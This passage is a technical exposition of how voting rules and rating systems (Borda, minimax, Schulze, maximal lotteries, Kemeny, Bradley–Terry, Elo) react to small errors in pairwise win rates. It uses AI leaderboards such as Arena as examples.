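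In general, a margin of 2·ln((n + 1)/γ)/ε + 1 ballots is enough to return the correct result with probability at least 1 − γ. This margin doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so a margin of twelve ballots is enough with a thousand voters or a million. However, this result requires someone to collect the true ballots. If voters instead add noise to their own ballots and each sends only one message, Hillebrand and colleagues show that the margin needed to identify a Condorcet winner grows roughly in proportion to n√M.

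## Rules that use the size of each majority

Soft edges remove the jump at one half, but the analyst has to choose a smoothing level. Several other rules use the win rates directly and have no such parameter. Borda's rule averages them, minimax takes the lowest, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs compare their sizes, and maximal lotteries treat them as payoffs in a game.

### The average win rate

The Borda score is an average of win rates, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, compared with 5 for the soft Copeland score at τ = 0.05. If one win rate is off by e and the others are exact, the score is off by at most e/(n − 1).

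The drawback is that the average depends on which opponents it includes. In the four-alternative example, a leads b by 0.597 to 0.533. If two exact copies of c join the list, a wins 49 percent of its comparisons with each copy and b wins 65 percent. Alternative b then leads by 0.580 to 0.554, even though neither alternative's win rate against the existing opponents has changed. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, note that copies can change the winner under both Borda's and Copeland's rules. This matters for AI leaderboards because a company can easily release several near-identical versions of a model, as *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* points out.

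Weighting the opponents differently doesn't solve the problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a way of training language models that favours answers with a high average win rate against a chosen mix of opponents, and prove that no fixed mix always puts the Condorcet winner first. In the earlier example, where a beats b and c with probability 0.501 and b beats c with probability 0.9, a comes first only if c makes up less than 0.25 percent of the mix. Whenever a table has a Condorcet winner, some mix puts that winner first, but finding the mix requires knowing something about the win rates. Chen and colleagues also describe a table with a clear majority order in which the choice of mix can put the best answer in any position except last.

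### The worst win rate

Minimax scores each alternative by its lowest win rate against any opponent. This score also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A Condorcet winner's lowest win rate is above one half, and every other alternative's is below one half because it loses to the Condorcet winner. Minimax therefore chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

The two rules disagree on the three-alternative example:

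| | Borda score | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| b | 0.700 | 0.499 |
| c | 0.300 | 0.100 |

Borda's rule picks b. Minimax picks a, but only by 0.002, so errors of more than 0.001 can change its choice. Ruling out such errors with 95 percent confidence takes about 2.4 million comparisons per pair, as many as the majority threshold needs. Fewer than 250 per pair are enough for Borda's choice of b. Any continuous score that always puts the Condorcet winner first has the same weakness as minimax. When P(a,b) falls below one half, the Condorcet winner changes from a to b, so the two must have equal scores when P(a,b) is exactly one half.

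Minimax is much more stable when the close pair isn't decisive. In the ten-alternative example, when P(1,10) drops from 0.501 to 0.499, alternative 1's score drops by the same 0.002 and every other alternative's score stays at 0.300, whereas the same error expanded the top cycle from one member to ten.

Scoring an alternative by its lowest win rate biases the score downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If an alternative's true win rate is 0.60 against each of nine opponents, the lowest of its nine estimates averages only about 0.53 with 100 comparisons per pair. The bias is larger with fewer comparisons, so alternatives with less data tend to get lower scores. The score also relies on a single estimate, whereas many of the errors cancel out in a Borda score.

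The other disadvantage is that minimax can choose an alternative that loses to every other one. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.65, and all three beat d with probability 0.55. The lowest win rate is 0.35 for a, b and c but 0.45 for d, so minimax chooses d.

### Schulze's path rule

Markus Schulze proposed a rule in 1997 that avoids this result. Like Alqithami's soft top-cycle score, it compares alternatives by the strongest chain between them, but it uses win rates instead of soft edges. A chain's strength is the lowest win rate along it, and the path strength from a to b is the strength of the strongest chain from a to b. Schulze's rule ranks a above b if the path strength from a to b is greater than from b to a. These comparisons never form a cycle.

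The path strengths in the four-alternative example, from row to column, are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.51 | – | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.51 | – | 0.51 |
| d | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | – |

For example, c wins 35 percent of its comparisons with b. But c wins 51 percent against a, and a wins 60 percent against b, so the path from c to b through a has a strength of 0.51. Schulze's method ranks the four options a, b, d, c. If a had won two more of its hundred comparisons with c, the ranking would be the same, but the top cycle would shrink from four members to one.

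Path strengths are calculated by taking minimums and maximums, so they too change by at most e. Two alternatives therefore keep their order if their path strengths differ by more than 2e. In the ten-alternative example, the path strength from alternative 1 to any rival is 0.70 and the path strength back to alternative 1 is 0.499, so alternative 1 stays first as long as every error is below 0.10.

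In the example where minimax chose d, Schulze's rule ties a, b and c ahead of d. The rule always ranks members of the top cycle above everything else, because each member beats every outsider directly, while any path from an outsider into the cycle must include a win rate below one half.

### A continuous rating

Schulze's order still jumps when two path strengths cross. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2008), in *A continuous rating method for preferential voting*, turned the order into a set of ratings that change continuously. When every voter compares every pair, the method works as follows:

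1. For each pair, subtract the smaller path strength from the larger. The result is the lead of the higher-ranked alternative.
2. List the alternatives in Schulze's order, breaking any ties arbitrarily.
3. At each boundary between neighbours in the list, find the smallest lead that any alternative above the boundary has over any alternative below it. This is the gap at that boundary.
4. Replace the lead between two alternatives by the largest gap between them in the list.
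5. For each alternative, add up its new leads over those below it and subtract the new leads of those above it. If the total is T, the rating is (n + 1 − T)/2.

Ratings run from 1, the best, to n, the worst. In the four-alternative example, the gaps between consecutive alternatives in the order a, b, d, c are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09. The new lead is 0.04 between b and d and 0.09 for every other pair. These leads give ratings of 2.365 for a, 2.480 for b, 2.520 for d and 2.635 for c. If c's win rate against a drops from 0.51 to 0.49, no rating changes by more than 0.03.

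Continuity is hard to prove because the list in the second step can change abruptly. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009), in *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case*, show that the ratings are still continuous. While the list stays the same, the other steps use only sums, differences, minimums and maximums, which are continuous. When a tie makes two lists possible, both give the same ratings.

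If every win rate is off by at most e, every lead is off by at most 2e, and so are the gaps. A rating is half the total of n − 1 new leads, so it is off by at most (n − 1)e. The same bound holds for the average ranks under Borda's rule, but unlike this rating, Borda's rule can pass over a Condorcet winner.

Camps and colleagues prove several other properties. Members of the top cycle always get better ratings than the rest, and adding exact copies of an alternative doesn't change the order of the others. An alternative is rated exactly 1 only if every voter prefers it to all the others. A sole winner that improves its results remains the sole winner, but a lower-placed alternative that improves its results can lose its lead over another and end up tied with it.

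In the final of a Latin dance competition in Blackpool in 2007, 11 judges ranked six couples in each of four dances. The 44 rankings contained several majority cycles. The official winner came fourth on the continuous rating, but the top four couples all had ratings between 3.36 and 3.43. For any two of those couples, the path strengths differed by just one ranking in 44, so the ratings correctly showed a near-tie.

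Two candidates can also get the same rating when a large majority prefers one to the other. In 1652 six noblemen ranked candidates, including the painter Diego Velázquez, for a post in the Spanish royal household. Five of the six put the architect Alonso Carbonel above Velázquez. A third candidate, Francisco de Rojas, tied with both on path strength, so the method gave all three the same rating.

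The noblemen's rankings were incomplete, so they need a more elaborate version of the method. One variant of Schulze's rule for such ballots allows only paths made of majority wins. Camps and colleagues point out that this restriction generally rules out a continuous rating, because it brings back a yes-or-no step. With complete ballots, the restriction doesn't change Schulze's order.

### Where ranked pairs jumps

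Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman and Thomas Zavist developed in the 1980s, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest. It accepts each one that would not form a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted majorities give a complete order.

This makes the rule fairly insensitive to a win rate crossing one half. The rule considers the narrowest majority last, after it has settled all the others. If the accepted majorities already imply an order for the two alternatives, reversing the narrowest one changes nothing. If they don't, no other alternative can rank between the two, so the reversal only swaps two neighbours. In the ten-alternative example, the majorities of 1 over 2 and 2 over 10 already put 1 above 10, so the error has no effect.

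A larger jump can occur when two majorities are nearly equal in size. Suppose c beats a with probability 0.70, b beats c with probability 0.601 and a beats b with probability 0.600. Ranked pairs accepts the first two and rejects the third, which gives the order b, c, a. If b's win rate against c drops to 0.599, the rule accepts a's win over b instead and the order becomes c, a, b. A change of 0.002 moves b from first place to last, although no win rate is near one half.

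Schulze's order makes the same jump in this example. The continuous rating doesn't, because a continuous rating that agrees with the order on both sides of a jump must give any two that swap places the same rating at the jump. Here b swaps with both a and c, so all three ratings are within 0.001 of 2, even though c beats a with probability 0.70.

It is unclear whether ranked pairs can have a similar rating. An earlier attempt produced a rating that wasn't continuous, and Camps and colleagues thought this was probably unavoidable if the rating was to keep the other properties they wanted. They later listed the question as open for ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule, and expected the answer to be no for both.

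### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery comes from a game in which two players each pick an alternative without seeing the other's choice. If one player picks a and the other picks b, the first wins P(a,b) − 1/2 and the second loses the same amount. Either player can also choose at random, with probability p(a) for each alternative a. These probabilities form a maximal lottery if

Σ p(a)·(P(a,b) − 1/2) ≥ 0 for every alternative b, summed over all a.

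Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that there is a lottery over the alternatives whose draw has at least an even chance of beating any fixed opponent. Dudík and colleagues call this lottery a von Neumann winner. Linear programming can find it quickly. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1, and adding exact copies of one alternative doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

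However, adding a different alternative can affect them. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer the first option to the second, so the second has probability zero. Adding a third option that loses to the second by a majority and beats the first creates a cycle, and each option then gets probability 1/3.

Brandl and Brandt (2026) recount in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that uses only the direction of each majority, so every win has the same payoff. Peter Fishburn's 1984 version also allows payoffs that depend on the size of the majority.

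The difference is easy to see in a three-way cycle. Suppose a beats b by a margin of x, b beats c by y, and c beats a by z. With margins as payoffs, the only maximal lottery is

p(a) = y/(x + y + z), p(b) = z/(x + y + z), p(c) = x/(x + y + z).

Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If all three margins are 0.01, each alternative has probability 1/3. If b's margin over c rises to 0.03, the probabilities become 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c.

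An error of 0.02 in one win rate therefore changes a's probability by 0.27, about 13 times the error. If all the margins were ten times smaller, the probabilities would be the same, but an error of 0.002 would cause the same change. The lottery varies continuously as long as the three majorities keep their directions, but no single Lipschitz constant holds for all such cycles.

If the payoffs are only the directions of the majorities, the lottery stays at one third each until a majority reverses. If they are the cubes of the margins, which Fishburn's definition also allows, a's probability would rise from 1/3 to 0.93. Brandl and Brandt's reason for using the margins themselves is that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries based on them are the only rule with two properties. The first, which cubed margins violate, is that if two groups of voters both choose the same lottery, the combined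 group must choose it too. The second is that if several similar alternatives replace one, they must share its probability in the same proportions as if they were the only alternatives.

Lotteries based on margins still jump when a win rate crosses one half. If the margins x and y are equal and z shrinks to zero, the probabilities of a and c each approach one half. Once a beats c, a is the Condorcet winner and has probability 1. When a and c are exactly tied, every lottery between these two is maximal. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* calls the rule continuous in the weaker sense that a limit of maximal lotteries is always maximal.

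The jump can be large. In the ten-alternative example, alternative 1 has probability 1 when P(1,10) is 0.501. When P(1,10) is 0.499, alternatives 1 and 10 each have a probability of 49.9 percent, and alternative 2 has the remaining 0.2 percent. Alternative 10 loses to eight of its nine opponents, and seven of those eight have probability zero. Using only the direction of each majority would give alternative 10 a probability of one third, so using the margins makes the result worse here.

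### What stays stable in a lottery

The lottery's guarantee is much less sensitive to errors in the win rates than its probabilities are. If we compute a maximal lottery from estimated win rates that are off by at most e, it has at least an even chance against every opponent according to the estimates, so its true chance is at least 1/2 − e. In the ten-alternative example, the lottery that gives alternative 10 nearly half the probability is almost as good by this standard as choosing alternative 1, because maximal lotteries protect against the worst opponent, and alternative 1's worst opponent beats it by only 0.001. An analyst who wants an alternative that is hard to beat may not mind the jump in probabilities, but it will mislead one who reads them as a measure of quality.

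The mix of voters can cause similar changes. In an example from *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every preference is held by 80 percent of users to 20. If 40 percent of all users speak English, models 1 and 3 each have probability 0.45 and model 2 has 0.09. If 49 percent do, models 1 and 3 each have almost one half. Just above 50 percent, model 1 has probability 1.

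The paper proposes a robust lottery, the one with the best worst-case result over a range of possible group mixes. In the Arena votes, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery, computed with languages as the groups and every mix allowed, spread its probability over four models. Its win rates on new votes differed from those on the data used to compute it by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the ordinary lottery.

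A theorem in the paper bounds the loss in performance from estimating the mix of groups on a sample of users. With four groups and 10,000 users, the robust lottery wins at least about 41 percent of comparisons with any model, with 95 percent confidence. With a million users, the figure is about 49 percent. The theorem assumes that the win rates within each group are known exactly, and it does not bound how much the lottery's probabilities change.

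### Regularised lotteries

Limiting the change in the probabilities requires a smoothing parameter after all. One method subtracts from each player's payoff a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities, namely τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same lottery and

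p(a) is proportional to exp(s(a)/τ),

where s(a) is a's average win rate against an opponent drawn from the same lottery. With two alternatives, p(a) is σ((P(a,b) − 1/2)/τ), which is exactly the soft edge.

For any number of alternatives, an error of at most e in the win rates changes each probability by at most e/(2τ). To prove this, let p and q be the lotteries for two tables P and Q that differ by at most e. In each lottery, the average win rate minus τ times the logarithm of the probability is the same for every alternative. We subtract these equations for q from those for p, multiply by p(a) − q(a) and add up over all alternatives. The constants cancel because p and q both add up to 1, and most of the payoff terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. This leaves

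τ·Σ (p(a) − q(a))·(ln p(a) − ln q(a)) ≤ e·Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least τ times the square of Σ |p(a) − q(a)|. The sum is therefore at most e/τ, and no single term |p(a) − q(a)| can be more than half of it.

In the three-way cycle, raising one margin from 0.01 to 0.03 gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With the regularised lottery at τ = 0.05, the same change moves the probabilities only from one third each to 0.34 for a, 0.37 for b and 0.29 for c.

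The disadvantage is that a regularised lottery may have less than an even chance against some opponents, though always at least 1/2 − τ·ln n. With ten alternatives, this minimum is 38 percent at τ = 0.05 and 48 percent at τ = 0.01. However, an error of 0.002 can change a probability by up to 0.10 at τ = 0.01, compared with 0.02 at τ = 0.05.

Holding the opponents fixed gives a simpler lottery, which Chen and colleagues study using the parameter β = 1/τ. If all opponents have equal weight, this lottery ranks the alternatives in Borda's order, so it is stable but can put a Condorcet winner second. Chen and colleagues also study repeated training, in which developers draw each round's opponents from the previous round's lottery. Any lottery that this process leaves unchanged is an equilibrium of the regularised game. But if the preferences contain a cycle and τ is too small, the probabilities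 can oscillate and never settle.

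## How sensitive fitted ratings and consensus rankings are

Leaderboards and sports federations usually publish a complete ranking, often with a numerical rating for each competitor. Most of the methods behind these rankings don't apply a majority threshold to each pair, so a win rate that crosses one half rarely has a large effect. Depending on the method, though, the result can be sensitive to near-ties between whole rankings, a few surprising votes, pairs that have never met, or the order in which games arrive.

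### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If every pair has met equally often, this is the ranking with the lowest total when we add up each lower-placed alternative's win rate against each alternative placed above it. An error of e in one win rate changes a ranking's total by at most e, so the total varies continuously, but the ranking with the lowest total can still change abruptly.

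The three-way cycle that made the ranked pairs winner change has the same effect here. In that example, c beats a with probability 0.70, a beats b with probability 0.600, and b's win rate against c drops from 0.601 to 0.599.

| Ranking | Cost at P(b,c) = 0.601 | Cost at P(b,c) = 0.599 |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 1.299 | 1.301 |
| c, a, b | 1.301 | 1.299 |
| Any other | at least 1.499 | at least 1.499 |

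Each cost changes by only 0.002, but b falls from first place to last because two rankings that order two of the three pairs differently have almost the same cost.

A ranking and its exact reverse can both be best only if every pair is exactly tied, which limits how far the best ranking can jump. The disagreement scores of the two rankings add up to the number of pairs, so if both were best, each would score half that number. That is also the average score of all rankings, so every ranking would be equally good, which happens only when every pair is tied.

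A win rate that crosses one half changes a consensus ranking much less. Unless other rankings are also tied, it can only swap two neighbours, because two rankings that differ in a single pair must have that pair next to each other. In the ten-alternative example, where alternative 1 barely beats 10, the order wouldn't change even if 10 won every comparison with 1. Putting 10 above 1 would also require moving each of the eight alternatives between them above 1 or below 10. Each of those changes would increase the ranking's disagreement with the win rates by at least 0.4, or at least 3.2 in total, while correcting the one pair would reduce it by at most 1.

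To be safe from errors of up to e, the best ranking must have a cost lower than every other ranking's by more than 2e times the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. With many alternatives, there are too many rankings to check one by one.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

If θ(a) is the rating of alternative a, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a beats b with probability σ(θ(a) − θ(b)), where σ is the logistic function. Leaderboards usually multiply the ratings by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 10 points means a win rate of 0.514, so even with 1,000 direct comparisons, the weaker alternative would win more of them about 18 percent of the time.

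The usual fit chooses the ratings that make the recorded results most likely. At that point, each alternative's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

Σ m(a,b)·(P̂(a,b) − σ(θ(a) − θ(b))) = 0 for every a, summed over all opponents b,

where m(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, and P̂(a,b) is the estimated win rate. If every pair has met equally often, the alternative with more wins therefore has the higher rating, so the order is the same as Borda's. It is just as insensitive to a single near-tied pair, and just as capable of passing over a Condorcet winner. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, show this with five votes that match the earlier Borda example, in which a beats both rivals by three votes to two but b has the higher Borda score. The Bradley–Terry fit also rates b higher.

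A single rating scale can't represent a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.65. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even chance for every pair. If a and b are compared nine times as often as each of the other pairs, a's rating rises to 45 points above c's and 90 above b's, even though the win rates are unchanged and c still beats a 65 percent of the time. When preferences are cyclic, the ranking therefore depends partly on how often each pair is compared.

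When two models have never been compared with each other, their relative ratings depend on the comparisons that connect them indirectly. Suppose two groups of five models are connected only by 20 comparisons between one model from each group. If those comparisons split 10 to 10, the two connecting models get equal ratings. If they split 12 to 8, the winner is 70 points ahead, and every other model in its group rises by 70 points relative to the other group. If they split 20 to 0, no finite ratings fit best. The ratings are finite and vary continuously only if, however we divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's practice of retiring models, often without notice, makes its rankings less reliable. Retired models can't be compared with new ones, so only the models that remain can connect the two.

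*Rank Centrality* (2012) introduces another way to compute ratings, which depends on the same connections. Imagine a random walk that moves from i to j with probability proportional to how often j beats i. The score of each alternative is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run, so an alternative scores well by beating others that score well. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) restates the method's error bound. If the data follow a Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons, then with high probability

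relative error ≤ C·r^(5/2)·(κ/ξ)·√(log n/(k·d)).

Here C is a constant, r is the ratio of the largest true strength to the smallest, k is the number of comparisons per compared pair, and d is the largest number of opponents any alternative has met. The ratio κ is d divided by the smallest such number. The spectral gap ξ measures how quickly a random walk spreads through the network of compared pairs.

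Quadrupling k halves the bound. A poorly connected network has a small ξ and so a large bound. In the example with two groups, a 12 to 8 result multiplies all the scores in one group by 1.5 relative to those in the other. The bound holds however small the margin between alternatives is, but it limits only the error in the scores, so two alternatives with nearly equal scores can still swap ranks.

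### A few influential votes

A Bradley–Terry fit combines all the votes, so it seems unlikely that a few of them could matter much. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested this by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

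1. Fit the ratings to all the votes and pick two models with close ratings, one inside the top k and one outside.
2. Give each vote a weight of 1, and calculate how quickly the difference between the two ratings would change if that weight were reduced.
3. Remove the votes that would narrow the difference most.
4. Fit the ratings again without those votes and check whether the models have really changed places.

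The last step rules out false alarms, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes, because votes that seem unimportant separately can have a large effect together. The numbers below are therefore enough to change the leader but may not be the minimum. The last column uses ranks based on confidence intervals, so several models can share first place, and any change in that group counts.

| Data | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
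|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by an AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | – |

Removing two of the human votes in Chatbot Arena, or 0.003 percent, made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Removing three changed the top five, and removing just one changed the top ten. In each of the two votes that decided first place, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B in one case and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's clearly better both times.

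Upsets affect ratings most because a vote's effect is roughly proportional to the difference between the result and the prediction. If the model predicts that a favourite will win 90 percent of the time, a loss counts nine times as much as a win. Even so, removing one such loss from a model with 5,000 votes raises its rating by only about 0.16 Elo points. Two votes were enough to swap the leaders, which suggests that the two were almost level.

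Huang and colleagues found evidence that near-ties at the top contribute to this sensitivity. Changing the leader required removing 38 votes after they excluded every game involving the second-place model, and 63 after they excluded the models in second to fifth place. But 63 is still only about 0.1 percent of the votes, so near-ties don't explain all of the sensitivity. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-bench, which compares only six models on 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, required removing 2.7 percent of the votes.

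Random data loss is much less harmful. When the researchers removed 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1 percent, it stayed first in 97 percent of trials. In every other data set, removing 1 percent at random never changed the leader. Their main result describes a worst case, which matters most if someone may have manipulated the votes or if a few careless voters cause most of the upsets.

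### How Arena reports near-ties

On 14 November 2025, LMArena (now Arena) announced a new way of reporting ranks. Arena now gives each model two figures. The raw rank is its position by rating, with no ties. The rank spread is a range of positions calculated from the confidence intervals:

- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
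- The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, a difference that corresponds to a 51 percent win rate. Another recent version of the table listed the top two models at 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5, each with a rank spread of 1 to 3. The leader had only 4,273 votes, compared with 20,779 for the runner-up. A newly added model can reach first place before it has many votes, so the top model's rating can be among the least certain in the table.

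The spread shows this uncertainty. Two models in that table both had a rating of 1485, but the spread was 13 to 34 for the one with 43,925 votes and 9 to 50 for the one with 3,995 votes.

The ends of a spread can still jump, because they depend on whether two intervals overlap at all. In the same table, the third model's interval ended at 1517 and the second model's began at 1517, after rounding. The third model's best possible rank was 1, but that rank would have been 2 if the second model's interval had begun slightly higher. Removing votes from Search Arena changed the group in first place sooner than it changed the leader, because the group changed as soon as one more interval overlapped the leader's. The spreads are also cautious. If two ratings are 8 points apart and each has an independent error of ±5, their intervals overlap, even though the gap is larger than the error in the difference,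 which is about ±7.

Some of Arena's other changes address the quality and distribution of the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes votes from users with unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons of two models. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had given the earlier answers, so Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both biases. LMArena's published code also reweights the data to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

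### Elo and the order of games

The original Elo system doesn't fit all the results together. It updates the two players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K·(result − predicted probability of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The traditional value of K is 32, so a single game can change a rating by up to 32 points, about 200 times the effect of the upset vote in the Bradley–Terry example.

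Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose a and b start level and each wins ten of their twenty games. A Bradley–Terry fit rates them equally in any order. But if a wins the first ten and b wins the last ten, Elo with K = 32 puts b ahead by 130 points, which corresponds to a 68 percent win rate for b. In the opposite order, a would be ahead by the same amount.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but less so for a fixed version of an AI model. With K = 4, the lead would be only about 4 points, but a new player's rating would take much longer to settle. Chatbot Arena once used Elo, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that settings like K can affect its rankings.

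Elo has the advantage that each update needs only the two players' current ratings and the result. An analyst who has all the results and needs only the final ratings can avoid Elo's dependence on the order of the results by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, or reduce it by averaging Elo ratings over many random orders.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues wanted ratings that, unlike Elo's, would put a Condorcet winner first. Their method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, looks for the ratings that minimise

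L = Σ N(a,b)·σ((θ(b) − θ(a))/τ), summed over all ordered pairs,

where N(a,b) is the number of votes that put a above b. Each term is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with those votes and close to N(a,b) if they clearly disagree. As τ approaches zero, the total approaches the number of contradicted comparisons, which is the quantity that Kemeny's rule minimises. An and colleagues' Soft Kemeny loss uses the same function.

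The ratings must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100. Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the best ratings always put it at the top of the range. The two terms for each pair combine into a constant plus

(N(a,b) − N(b,a))·σ((θ(b) − θ(a))/τ).

If a is the Condorcet winner, the first factor is positive for every opponent b. Raising a's rating shrinks the second factor, so it always reduces the loss until the rating reaches the upper limit. This holds for any τ above zero. Other alternatives can also reach the limit and tie with a.

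This guarantee brings back the problem at one half, because the method smooths rating differences rather than win rates. In the earlier example, a beats b and c with probability 0.501 each, and b beats c with probability 0.9. The table gives the exact best ratings for a range of 0 to 100 and τ = 1.

| | P(a,b) = 0.501 | P(a,b) = 0.499 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 50 |
| b | 53 | 100 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

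A change of 0.002 in one win rate moves two ratings by about half the scale. With only two alternatives, the ratings of 100 and 0 would swap. Gradient descent, which improves the ratings in small steps, may not reach these ratings in practice, because such narrow majorities hardly affect the steps. The computed ratings would then be more stable, but they might not rank the Condorcet winner first.

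Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best ratings, because the loss can have several local minima. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib. When a Condorcet winner existed, gradient descent ranked it first in 92 to 100 percent of cases with up to 500 alternatives, depending on the number of alternatives, but in only 56 percent with more than 500. On the 865 sets with at most ten alternatives, they could also compute Kemeny's ranking exactly, and the two methods disagreed on at most 4.3 percent of pairs on average. An exact search for the best ratings was numerically unreliable with five or more alternatives.

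They also tried a Fenchel–Young loss, which compares the rank positions in each vote with those obtained by adding random noise to the ratings. This loss is convex, so gradient descent can reliably find its minimum. But minimizing it puts b first in the five-vote example, as the Bradley–Terry fit does, so it loses the guarantee for Condorcet winners.

The method's main practical advantage is with sparse data. In one simulation, 20 players with known strengths competed in contests of four. The researchers varied the number of contests from 5 to 200, ran each setting 200 times, and counted the pairs each method put in the wrong order. When at least 59 percent of pairs had never met, both of the method's loss functions made the fewest mistakes, whether the players in a contest were random or similar in strength. Elo did about as well with random contests but worse with similar players. Borda's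 rule and maximal lotteries did badly, especially with similar players. When fewer than half of the pairs had never met, ranked pairs matched the new method in contests between similar players, and its mistakes involved players closer in strength.

The largest test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players. Fewer than one in 2,000 of the possible pairs of players had met. The researchers fitted ratings to most of the games and predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Each game has 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would misorder 10.5 on average. Ratings fitted with the soft Kemeny-style loss misordered 8.10 pairs per game and those fitted with the Fenchel–Young loss 8.05, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland's rule. The improvement is small, and errors began to rise again when training continued too long.

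*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method to combine rankings of 16 algorithms, treating each game as a voter. The paper cites the roughly 21 trillion possible orders of 16 candidates as its reason for not using Kemeny's rule directly. An exact solution is still feasible at this size, because a program can build the best order step by step from the 65,536 subsets of the candidates. Approximation is more useful for a few dozen candidates or more, when exact computation can become impractical. But if two very different rankings have nearly the same Kemeny score, a better approximation to Kemeny's rule will also reproduce the rule's jump from one to the other.
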